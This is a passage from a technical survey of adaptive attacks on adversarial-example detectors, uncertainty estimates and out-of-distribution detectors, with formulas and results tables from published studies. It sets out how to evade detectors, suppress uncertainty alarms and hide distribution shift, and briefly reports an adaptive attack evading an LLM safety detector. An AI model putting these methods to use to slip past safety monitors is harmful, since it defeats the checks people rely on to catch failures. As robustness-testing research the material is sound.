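A joint attack can fail because the detector is good or because the optimisation is bad, and a careless tester will credit the detector in both cases. A badly scaled loss is one common fault. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector used a version of G, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The detector's uncertainty score is computed from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked throughout the search. A loss built from logits solved the problem.

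*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar fault in the published tests of another detector. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, can have a gradient near 1 when the network is undecided and below 0.00001 when it is confident. PGD normally avoids this problem by using only the sign of the gradient, but the code for these tests omitted that step. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of images with cross-entropy and 32% with a logit-based loss like ℓ above. A gap that large between two reasonable losses suggests that the attack isn't working properly.

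Some detectors contain a step that has no useful gradient. For example, one detector borrowed from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, takes the differences between neighbouring pixels, rounds them and counts how often each pair of values occurs. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) did this for the counting step in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Their attack succeeded on 98.8% of images, while the best attack by the detector's designers had succeeded on less than 3%. Bryniarski and colleagues had replaced the detector's final classifier with a small neural network, so the result mainly shows that the pixel statistics offer little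 protection.

The approximation has to closely resemble the real step, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it for steps that are far from smooth. For those steps, an attacker can estimate the slope by sampling points around the image. They did this against a classifier deliberately designed to make gradients useless. Its adversarially trained version, whose training set included attacked images, had a reported accuracy of 50% under attack. Averaging gradients over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step of the attack reduced that to 0.16%.

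Random steps cause another kind of failure, since a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages over n draws r₁ to rₙ:

∇ₓ E[ J(x, r) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σₖ ∇ₓ J(x, rₖ)

ME-Net, a classifier that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image, classified 35% of attacked images correctly when the attack computed the gradient from one random draw of pixels per step. When the attack averaged the gradient over 40 draws per step, accuracy fell to 15%. The averaging has to happen at every step. Tramèr and colleagues found that another defence's designers had instead run several attacks with unstable gradients and averaged the resulting images, which helps very little.

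### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

The most basic difficulty is how to add the two goals together. Many attacks minimise the classification loss plus λ times the detector's score, and the result can be sensitive to λ. In the two-number example, the attacker minimises (3x₁ + x₂) + λ|x₁ − x₂| and stops when the class flips. With λ below 0.43, the detector flags the input. With larger values, the attack evades the detector but has to move the input further. If the budget is a distance of 1.3, only values of λ between about 0.43 and 0.53 succeed. A tester who tried only 0.1, 1 and 10 would miss this range and conclude that the detector had withstood the attack.

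In a real network the right weight varies from image to image, and Bryniarski and colleagues point out that it may also change during the search. In the typical failure, which they call "perturbation waste", the attack pushes the detector's score far below the threshold, where lowering it further doesn't help, and has no budget left to change the label.

Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, works at each step only on a goal it hasn't yet reached. If the classifier doesn't yet give the target label, the step lowers the classification loss. Otherwise, it lowers the detector's score. This removes λ, but the steps may undo one another. From (−0.2, 0.6), the fastest way to reduce the difference is to raise x₁ and lower x₂ by equal amounts. This makes the sum positive again, so the classifier returns to "stop sign" and the next step has to lower the classification loss again.

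Orthogonal gradient descent removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. When the attack works on the detector's score S, it doesn't follow ∇S but

u = ∇S − ( (∇S · ∇ℓ) / ‖∇ℓ‖² ) · ∇ℓ

which is at right angles to the gradient of the classification loss. In the example, the direction becomes (1, −3), along the line where the sum is 0. The difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5 while the label stays wrong, and the attack arrives at (−0.125, 0.375), the best possible point. A real network is curved, so the correction holds only approximately and the attack needs small steps.

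Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training that attract attacks, then looks for traces of those patterns. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier with a second one that processes a transformed copy of the image. The fourth detector uses steganalysis. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label without an alarm. The attacks had a budget of 0.01 of the pixel range, and the detectors raised false alarms on 5% of clean images.

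| Detector | Attack in the original paper | Selective | Orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% |

With the more usual budget of 8/255, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. At the smaller budget, neither method was always better. A tester who tried only the orthogonal version on dense layer analysis would have reported that the detector stopped most attacks, so testers should run both. Bryniarski and colleagues also advise against applying their method blindly.

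### The odds test, and attacks that imitate genuine images

All the attacks so far lower the detector's score directly. Sometimes it is easier to make the attacked image resemble a clean one in whatever the detector measures. The clearest case is the odds test, which Roth and colleagues published in 2019. It caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10, with false alarms on only 1% of clean images.

The odds test relies on how an image responds to noise. An ordinary attack often leaves the image in a small pocket of the wrong class, surrounded by the true one, and random noise tends to push it back out. For the predicted class y and every other class i, the detector averages over random noise δ and computes

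Oᵢ(x) = E[ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Z_y(x + δ) ] + ( Z_y(x) − Zᵢ(x) )

Roth and colleagues' detector raises an alarm if the result is too high for any class. They had considered an attacker who averages over the noise, and the detector still caught most of those attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues explain this by looking at the two parts of the formula separately. The first is high when noise often changes the network's answer, as is typical of attacks that make the smallest possible change to the image. The second is high when the network is unusually confident, as is typical of PGD. Averaging over noise lowers only the first part, but an image has to be ordinary in both respects to pass.

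Two teams attacked the odds test by making an image's logits resemble those of genuine images from another class. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, computed the average logits of genuine images in each class, with and without noise, and moved the attacked image's logits towards the averages for the target class. With a budget of 8/255 and false alarms on 5% of clean images, the test caught at most 2.2% of the attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues used the logits of a single genuine image xₜ from another class as the target and minimised ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖². The test caught 17% of their attacked images, and none after they added averaging over noise to the attack.

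Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the defense by replacing the statistical test with a small network that takes the same logits as input and training it on the imitating images. The new detector caught 62.7% of new images from the same attack, but only 1.7% when the attack targeted it too. They then alternated between attacking and retraining for 25 rounds. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations, but only 2.9% of images from a new attack on it. They conclude that no detector can rely on logit statistics. Tests on one network and one dataset don't support a conclusion that broad, but they do show how misleading it is to retest a repaired detector with the attack that prompted the repair.

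### Thirteen defences, five of them with a detector

The odds test was one of thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues selected from leading machine-learning conferences. Eight are designed to classify attacked inputs correctly, and the other five are detectors or include a detection step. Nearly all thirteen papers already included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found stronger attacks on every defence using only known techniques. The original tests of the other four detectors had instructive faults.

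One detector for speech recognition transcribes the first part of a recording separately and checks the result against the start of the full transcript. Its designers had attacked it with no limit on the size of the change, and some attacks still failed. That should have been a warning that the attacks were weak, because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole recording. Tramèr and colleagues altered recordings so that the full recording and its opening parts produced matching text, and their attack succeeded every time. The largest change to any sound sample, on a scale of 65,536 values, rose from a median of 41 without the detector to 46 with it.

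Another detector accepts an image only if the prediction survives random noise and a short attack can change it. The second check is there because attacked images with very high confidence lie unusually far from the boundary between classes. The detector's designers had tried to evade it with an attack that summed four losses. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and searched the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passes both checks. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images.

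The third was a classifier built from generative networks, which rejected inputs with unusual class probabilities. It used several networks, random sampling and four scoring terms, but only one of the terms mattered. An attack that ignored the detection step still avoided detection for 80% of MNIST images and 90% of CIFAR-10 images. An attack that gave an image the internal features of a genuine image from another class succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

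Only the last of these detectors showed substantial resistance. It had one adversarially trained detector for each class, and an input had to pass the detector for the class the classifier predicted. The designers' attack raised the scores of all the wrong classes at once, which wasted budget on detectors the system would never use. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. The share of images on which the system withstood the attack fell from 30% to 11%, and from 55% to 37% in a second version of the design. More steps and restarts lowered robustness by only one more percentage point. They note that even 37% is less than adversarial training achieves for a classifier with no detector.

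These cases led Tramèr and colleagues to conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They argue that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving a standard attack is therefore only a first check, and a tester has to find out what each detector depends on.

### Imitating a whole distribution

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, try to build a general-purpose attack all the same. Many detectors assume that attacked and genuine images differ statistically somewhere inside the network. The statistical indistinguishability attack (SIA) removes that difference for a whole batch of images X′ at once:

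minimise γ · Σₗ MMDₗ(G, X′) + Σⱼ J(x′ⱼ, tⱼ)

Here G is a set of genuine images from the target classes, and the second sum is the usual loss for giving each image its target label. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of points are by comparing the similarities within each set with those between the sets. SIA sums the MMD over every layer l of the network.

The batch test in Carlini and Wagner's study also used this measure, but on raw pixels, and it failed. SAMMD, a later detector, applies it to the network's features and is far more sensitive. It detected ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 in every batch of 30 images. When SIA matched only the layer SAMMD uses, SAMMD detected 1% of batches of 100 images, but tests on most of the earlier layers still detected 80% to 100%. When SIA matched all layers, detection fell to 3% or less at every layer, and 97% of the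 images were still misclassified.

The defender did better with much more data or when the attacker knew less. Given 2,000 attacked images, half of them used for training, SAMMD detected 78% of the batches. Attacked images made on one network fooled a second network of the same type only 46% of the time, and a test at the best layer detected 84% of batches of 100 such images.

SIA was also effective against detectors that judge each input separately, as most systems must. To catch 95% of PGD attacks, the density detector had to reject 40% of clean images. To catch 95% of SIA attacks, it had to reject 95% of clean images, which is no better than chance. The rejection rate rose from 34% to 92% for a similar detector and from 56% to 88% for the odds test. The odds test therefore kept a little of its power against SIA, although attacks designed specifically for it had left almost none. SIA is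 a useful first test, but a detector that withstands it still needs to be tested against an attack designed for that detector.

SIA can also hide ordinary changes in the data that would normally trigger an alarm. Engineers use shift detectors to find out when a product's inputs no longer resemble its training data, for instance after a change in the weather. One such detector always detected a switch from photographs of Boeing 737s to Boeing 747s, but never did after Kaya and colleagues altered the 747 images, even when given 300 of them. Detection of artificial snow likewise fell from 100% to 0%. The attack also reduced a leading OOD detector to chance performance. An attacker who controls the input stream could therefore suppress the warning that a system has left its intended conditions, and a safety analysis may rely on that warning to catch ordinary failures.

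### Detectors from 2024 to 2026

Papers on new detectors now commonly include joint attacks. *USAD* (2026) subtracts its detection statistic from the classification loss, *GraphRectify* (2026) runs four attacks that target the classifier and detector together, and *GeoDetect* (2026) includes selective gradient descent. Detectors often do poorly against these attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Its robust accuracy under a joint attack was only 21% to 23% with a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images. The exact figure depended on how the attack weighted fooling the classifier against evading the detector. For language models, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack evaded its detector, and it claims success only for unsafe inputs that were not adapted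 to the detector.

The more promising approach is to train the detector on attacks against itself, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a version of this idea in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy, the verifier, to correctly label even images that fool the original. The detection score is one minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer. Each training image comes from a joint attack on the classifier and the current verifier.

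For comparison, they also attacked four common detectors using each detector's own score. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector accepted when its threshold was set to reject about 5% of clean images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger pictures of animals and vehicles.

| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
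| Softmax confidence, 8/255 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy score, 8/255 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, 8/255 | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Classifier on activations, 8/255 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier, 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, total distortion up to 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The four common detectors miss almost all of the attacks. The verifier does much better at a perturbation limit of 8/255 because it was trained on joint attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 got past it.

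The distortion budget probably explains part of the apparent failure against an unfamiliar type of attack in the last row of the table. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distortion of only 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows much more distortion. STL-10 images at their original size have nine times as many values, which makes 3.0 a tighter limit than 8/255 per value, and the verifier did better on them.

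Even at 8/255, the true acceptance rate is probably higher than the table suggests. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran three attacks with that budget and got almost the same result each time, but all three are closely related to PGD, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that similar attacks tend to fail together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no selective or orthogonal attack. They also gave each attack only one wrong class to aim for, but an attacker who would accept any wrong answer could try all nine and keep whichever passes. On the medical rating scale described earlier, D would stay at 10 against this attacker, so the verifier would earn no credit.

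## Testing uncertainty estimates under attack

An uncertainty estimate only has to be high when the network is wrong, whatever the cause, so in principle it could catch attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The estimate is often high when an attack fools the network, as long as the attacker ignores the estimate.

### Why fooled networks are often unsure

Much of the early evidence comes from a dropout detector that Feinman and colleagues proposed in 2017. It raises an alarm if the network's predictions for the same image vary too much between passes. Carlini and Wagner tested it on MNIST, where it caught 96% of the images from simple attacks, with false alarms on less than 1% of clean images. Against their own stronger attack, which also wasn't designed to evade the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

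Ledda and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation. To change the label, an attack has to move the image across the boundary between two classes. Both classes are about equally likely at the boundary, so uncertainty is high. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image in this region. If it continues, it pushes the image deeper into the wrong class and uncertainty falls again. Uncertainty rose and fell this way in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A high detection rate may therefore mean only that the attack stopped early.

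Some networks' uncertainty doesn't rise even under attacks that ignore it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, a widely used model that classifies an image by comparing it with short written descriptions. The paper tested CLIP on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, using a budget of only 1/255. Both attacks target only the label, yet CLIP could be less uncertain about the attacked images than about the clean ones. The same trend appeared on several other datasets.

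### The dropout detector under an adaptive attack

The dropout detector's score is the variance of the predictions. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from pass r, and there are L passes, then

U(x) = (1/L) · Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σᵣ Fᵣ(x) ‖²

Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02. If two passes disagree about the dog as the two networks did earlier, with one giving "road" 98% and the other giving "person" 95%, U is 0.44, well above the threshold. If they instead give "person" 98% and 90%, and "car" 1% both times, U is only 0.003. The detector accepts this wrong answer because U measures only whether the passes agree.

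Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, with its badly scaled loss, left 60% of the images detected. For the second attempt, they dropped U from the objective altogether. They drew K random dropout patterns, which gave them K fixed networks with logits Z₁ to Z_K, and added up the ordinary classification loss for the target class t:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′), where ℓⱼ is the loss computed from Zⱼ

Once all the sampled networks classify the input as t, a network with a new random pattern very probably will too. The passes then give similar outputs, so U is small. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

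The attack did need larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level at which people begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 1.1 is about 5/255 per value, which is less than the usual limit of 8/255.

Carlini and Wagner see the larger distortion the attack needs as a partial success for the defence. An attacker who knows the weights still can't predict which units dropout will switch off on the next pass, so the attack has to work on networks the attacker hasn't seen. An attacker without the weights faces nearly the same problem. The MNIST images also fooled a dropout network trained on different data, succeeding 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner considered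 randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

For a safety analysis, the fivefold increase matters only if something limits the attacker to smaller changes. Without such a limit, the detector's coverage on these tests was about 2%.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

The attacks so far have to produce a wrong answer and hide it. The scrambling attack by Galil and El-Yaniv changes only the confidence. If κ(x) is the network's confidence in its current label, the attack takes one step:

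x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓκ(x)) if the label is right

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓκ(x)) if the label is wrong

The attack halves ε up to 15 times to keep the label the same, and if that fails it leaves the image unchanged.

Two hypothetical road scenes show the effect. The first is an empty road with logits of 7 for road, 3 for person and 2 for car. The second contains the dog from the earlier example, whose pixels the network labels "road" with logits of 5, 4 and 2. The detector's score is one minus the highest probability, and the alarm threshold is 0.20. The attack shifts the road and person logits by 1.5 in opposite directions.

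| Scene | Logits before | Score before | Logits after | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty road, labelled correctly | 7, 3, 2 | 0.02 | 5.5, 4.5, 2 | 0.28 |
| Dog, labelled "road" | 5, 4, 2 | 0.29 | 6.5, 2.5, 2 | 0.03 |

Before the attack, the detector flags the dog. After the attack, it flags the empty road and misses the dog. The network still labels both "road", so its accuracy is unchanged.

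The next table shows the error rate among accepted predictions on ImageNet, averaged over all thresholds, when the attacker knows the whole system. If a network with an overall error rate e ranked its predictions at random, this average would be about e, or 22% to 28% for these networks. If it ranked every error above every correct answer, the average would be e + e · ln(1/e), which the last column shows.

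| Uncertainty estimate | No attack | Budget 0.0005 | Budget 0.005 | Worst possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 58% |
| Softmax, EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 29.2% | 55.3% | 56% |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet-50 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 56% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet-50 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 56% |
| Dropout, 30 passes, MobileNetV2 | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 64% |

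With a budget of 0.005, all five estimates come close to the worst possible ranking, and a user would do much better accepting predictions at random. The budget of 0.0005 is mainly of theoretical interest, since it is about an eighth of one brightness step and an ordinary image file would round it away. At that budget, the ensembles resist the attack clearly better than a single network, and the larger ensemble resists it best, but most of this advantage is gone at 0.005.

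The result for dropout comes from an attack that ignored dropout and lowered or raised the softmax confidence of a single pass with all units switched on. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked the dropout score directly, but at a budget of 0.005 this did less damage than the softmax attack in three of the four set-ups they tried. They suspect that softmax gives the attacker better control over the distance to the class boundary. A tester who attacks only the score that the product uses could therefore overestimate how well that score resists attack.

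SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training which inputs to reject, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. One version accepted 64.8% of the test images and misclassified 0.12% of those. Under a softmax attack with a budget of 0.005, the error rate at the same acceptance rate rose to 7.96%. Nearly every misclassified image was therefore accepted, since the network misclassifies 5.17% of all test images and accepting all of its errors would give a rate of 7.98%.

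The danger is probably greater than these numbers indicate, because the attack takes only one gradient step, and Galil and El-Yaniv expect a version with many small steps to be stronger. In a failure analysis, the occurrence rating stays the same because the attack causes no new errors, but ordinary errors that the detector used to catch now go undetected.

### Lowering uncertainty without knowing the right answer

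Unlike the scrambling attack, the overconfidence and underconfidence attacks that Ledda and colleagues described in 2023 push the uncertainty in one direction for every image, whether its label is right or wrong:

minimise γ · U(x + δ), with δ inside the budget

The attack lowers the uncertainty when γ = 1 and raises it when γ = −1. Ledda and colleagues' "stabilizing attack" lowers it by pushing all the predictions towards the class that is already the most likely. This reduced both the variance and the entropy more than the most obvious method, which is to minimise the variance of the predictions directly.

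Entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, is another common uncertainty score. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Ledda and colleagues' attacks reduced the variance of a five-network ensemble to about 0.000001 and that of a dropout network to about 0.0001, without reducing accuracy. They conclude that ensembles are the least robust of the methods they compared, while Galil and El-Yaniv had found them more robust than a single network. Galil and El-Yaniv took one small step and measured how well the scores still separated right from wrong answers, whereas Ledda and colleagues took 150 steps with a larger budget and measured how low the variance could go. An ensemble's members are also fixed, so an attacker can optimise against all of them, while dropout draws new random patterns for every image. The disagreement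 matters little in practice here, because both variances are far below the 0.02 at which Carlini and Wagner's detector raised an alarm.

Ledda and colleagues then mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not seen in training. Without an attack, rejecting the most uncertain images removed mostly CIFAR-100 images. As the attacker was allowed to make larger changes to the CIFAR-100 images, the detectors began to reject CIFAR-10 images first.

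Methods that need only one pass are easier to attack. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) learns a central point for each class in feature space, assigns an image to the nearest centre, and uses the distance as the uncertainty. Moving an image's features towards a wrong centre therefore both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker has no trade-off to make. Small changes to unfamiliar images did serious damage, although even larger changes did not bring all of these images close to a centre.

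The attack on segmentation is more worrying for vehicles. A segmentation network labels every pixel, and its uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects and where it has missed part of one. Minimising the variance left much of the uncertainty at the edges, so Ledda and colleagues pushed every pixel's predicted label towards the most common class, usually "background", with a budget of 2/255. This removed the objects and their edges from the output, and the uncertainty fell across the whole image. They illustrate this with two example images. In a road scene, the equivalent would be a pedestrian who is missing from the output, with no raised uncertainty where they should be.

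### Bayesian networks

Dropout and ensembles both approximate a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. It predicts by averaging the outputs from many sets of weights drawn from that distribution. The evidence so far suggests that a closer approximation is no safer from an attacker, though it might give more trustworthy uncertainty estimates.

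Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained a small Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each on MNIST digits. They also showed it images of the letters A to J from the notMNIST dataset. Without an attack, the entropy of its predictions was low for digits and higher for letters, so it could be used to detect unfamiliar images.

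The attack moves the network's average prediction towards a chosen target, estimating the gradient from random draws of the weights. The target was an equal probability for every class if the input was a digit, and certainty about one class if it was a letter. With a total distortion of at most 0.5, the attack nearly erased the difference in entropy between letters and digits. On an equal mixture of both, accuracy among the most certain predictions dropped sharply at every threshold.

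Arce and colleagues found it easier to raise the entropy of digits than to lower that of letters, so false alarms may be easier to cause than missed detections. This isn't a general rule, however. In their linear regression with ten training points, even a large change to an input among the training data failed to quadruple the variance of its prediction. The variance was low because training data lay nearby, so an attacker would have had to move the input far away from them.

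The attacker doesn't need access to the target network either. In a separate experiment, a Bayesian network estimated the quality of a wine from laboratory measurements, and the attacker altered the measurements to raise the predicted quality. Attacks computed on a different architecture worked almost as well as attacks computed on the target itself. All these networks are tiny by current standards, but much larger ensembles and dropout networks failed in the same way, so small size doesn't explain the result.

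### Calibration and adversarial training

Some systems use the confidence itself, not only an alarm threshold. They need the network to be calibrated, so that predictions with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) summarises four attacks on calibration designed by Obadinma and colleagues. One raises every confidence, and another lowers every confidence. The third follows Galil and El-Yaniv in raising confidence for errors and lowering it for correct answers. The fourth gives each image a random confidence, which does less harm but produces a more natural-looking spread of scores. Obadinma and colleagues also proposed two defences, one that includes the third attack in training and one that adjusts the scores afterwards.

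The 2024 study asks whether a special defence is needed at all, or whether ordinary adversarial training also protects the uncertainty. Its theoretical argument concerns a problem with two classes. Suppose that the true probability of the first class is z, and that an attacker can shift the network's output by β. Normal training leads the network to output z. The best output under adversarial training is

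α = z − β · (2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.82. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident, so an attacker who wants to make it overconfident has to raise its confidence by more. An attacker who wants to make it less confident has to push inputs toward the class boundary, where entropy is highest, and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach. The argument assumes unlimited data and training that reaches an exact balance between attacker and defender, and Ledda and colleagues treat it as a guide, not as a proof about real networks.

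Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained networks with attacks on the entropy of their predictions. For each image they measured the "uncertainty span", the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the attack could reach. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across networks, out of a maximum possible entropy of 2.30. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27 out of 6.91. Another CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.15, but they mark that figure as unreliable because the network's design interferes with gradients.

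A narrow span alone doesn't make a good detector. A network that is equally unsure about every image has a span of zero but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The network with the span of 0.34 is somewhat like this, since its confidence on clean images averaged 39 percentage points below its accuracy. The study also includes no normally trained network for comparison, so the tables can't show how much of the robustness comes from the training.

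Most of the CIFAR-10 networks were still underconfident, or nearly calibrated, after an attack that raised their confidence. On ImageNet, one ResNet-50 was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images, but under attack its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 28 percentage points. The four larger and more recent ImageNet networks remained slightly underconfident under attack.

The most useful test for a safety analyst used entropy to detect unfamiliar images. Six of the CIFAR-10 networks received images from ten classes absent from their training data, and the attack lowered the entropy of the networks' predictions on those images.

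| Unseen classes, six networks | No attack | Budget 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, five networks | 0.82–0.84 | 0.64–0.68 |
| AUROC, sixth network | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| FPR95, all six | 51–70% | 69–100% |

Ledda and colleagues point out that most of these detectors got worse but did not fail completely, whereas undefended detectors had failed completely in their earlier study. When the unfamiliar images were MNIST digits, the attack lowered the AUROC by less than 0.1. But even before the attack, all six networks missed enough images from unseen classes to be rated D = 10 on the medical rating scale.

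Galil and El-Yaniv had also tested an adversarially trained network, with less encouraging results. At a budget of 0.0005, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 14.5%, half that of the normal version. At 0.005 it was 57.0%, slightly worse than the normal version's 55.3%. Their network was trained with a method meant to improve recognition of ordinary images, which may explain some of the difference. They suggest training on their attack, or on a wider range of small budgets, because ordinary adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to flip the label.

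### Training the evidence behind the prediction

Two recent defences have the network output an amount of evidence for each of C classes instead of only a probability. The amounts α₁ to α_C define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the total. Amounts of 8, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of 80%, as do amounts of 80, 10 and 10, but the second prediction is based on ten times as much evidence. One measure of uncertainty due to a lack of evidence is C / (total + C), which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

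Lu and colleagues reinterpret CLIP's outputs as evidence of this kind and fine-tune its image encoder so that an attacked image produces nearly the same evidence as the clean one. Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. The best earlier method was about as accurate under attack, at 30.5%, but reached only 49.9% on clean images. With a budget of 2/255, the new method's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than its competitors' did. The tests show that the method corrects the false confidence that ordinary attacks cause in CLIP. However, they used PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack, which all try to change the predicted label, so they don't cover an attacker who optimises for low uncertainty.

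*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares many versions of adversarial training under the same conditions. Several made the network more accurate under attack but worse at ranking its errors as more uncertain than its correct predictions. Such a network makes fewer mistakes, but a detector catches a smaller share of them. The 2024 results should therefore not be read as a general endorsement of adversarial training, since the uncertainty span doesn't measure this ranking.

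Their remedy, evidential adversarial training, attacks the evidence during training. For each training image, PGD searches for the change that most distorts the logarithms of the evidence. The network then learns to classify the clean image correctly and to keep the evidence for the changed image close to that for the original. The detector rejects a prediction when the entropy of the class probabilities is too high.

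Sournac and colleagues use the logarithms of the evidence values because limiting how much they change also limits how much the class probabilities can change. If no log-evidence value moves by more than ρ, every class probability stays within a factor of e^(2ρ) of its original value. With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 50% can rise to at most 61%. This is a strong guarantee if ρ is known for every possible attack, but training only reduces the largest change that PGD finds, and a better search might find a larger one.

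In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the method achieved a better combination of accuracy and error ranking than earlier forms of adversarial training, averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. AutoAttack searches for a wrong label without taking entropy into account, so this comparison shows how the detector handles errors that were not designed to evade it. A test for detection credit would have to search for misclassified images with entropy below the threshold.

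## Testing out-of-distribution detectors under attack

To cause a silent failure with an ordinary image, an attacker must make the model mislabel it and also evade the detector. With an OOD input, such as a photograph of a knee sent to a chest X-ray model, the attacker only has to evade the detector. This leaves a single objective, so testers can run plain PGD on the detector's score.

### Attacks in both directions

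A high score S(x) means a suspicious input, so an attacker who wants to hide an OOD input takes steps that lower the score:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓS(xₜ)) )

An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm starts from an ordinary input and takes steps that raise it:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓS(xₜ)) )

In papers that score familiarity instead of suspicion, the attacker raises the familiarity of an OOD input or lowers that of an ordinary one.

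A simplified detector shows why small changes are enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that shifts each value up or down by 8/255 typically moves the score by about 0.02, because most of the shifts cancel out. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift so that their effects add up can move the score by 0.96. A detector can therefore be insensitive to camera noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

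Such attacks often push the AUROC below 0.5. A value near 0 is worse than chance, because nearly every OOD input gets a lower OOD score than nearly every ordinary input. At exactly 0, any threshold low enough to catch a single OOD input also rejects every ordinary input, whereas tossing a coin would catch half of the OOD inputs and reject half of the ordinary ones. Reversing the detector's decisions would not help, because the attacker could stop attacking, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.995 on unaltered inputs would then score 0.005.

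### Eight unfamiliar datasets

Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran both attacks on a wide range of detectors. The ordinary images came from CIFAR-10 and the OOD images from eight other datasets: MNIST digits, birds, flowers, household objects, three collections of scenes, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The budget was 8/255. The AUROC values below are averages over the eight datasets.

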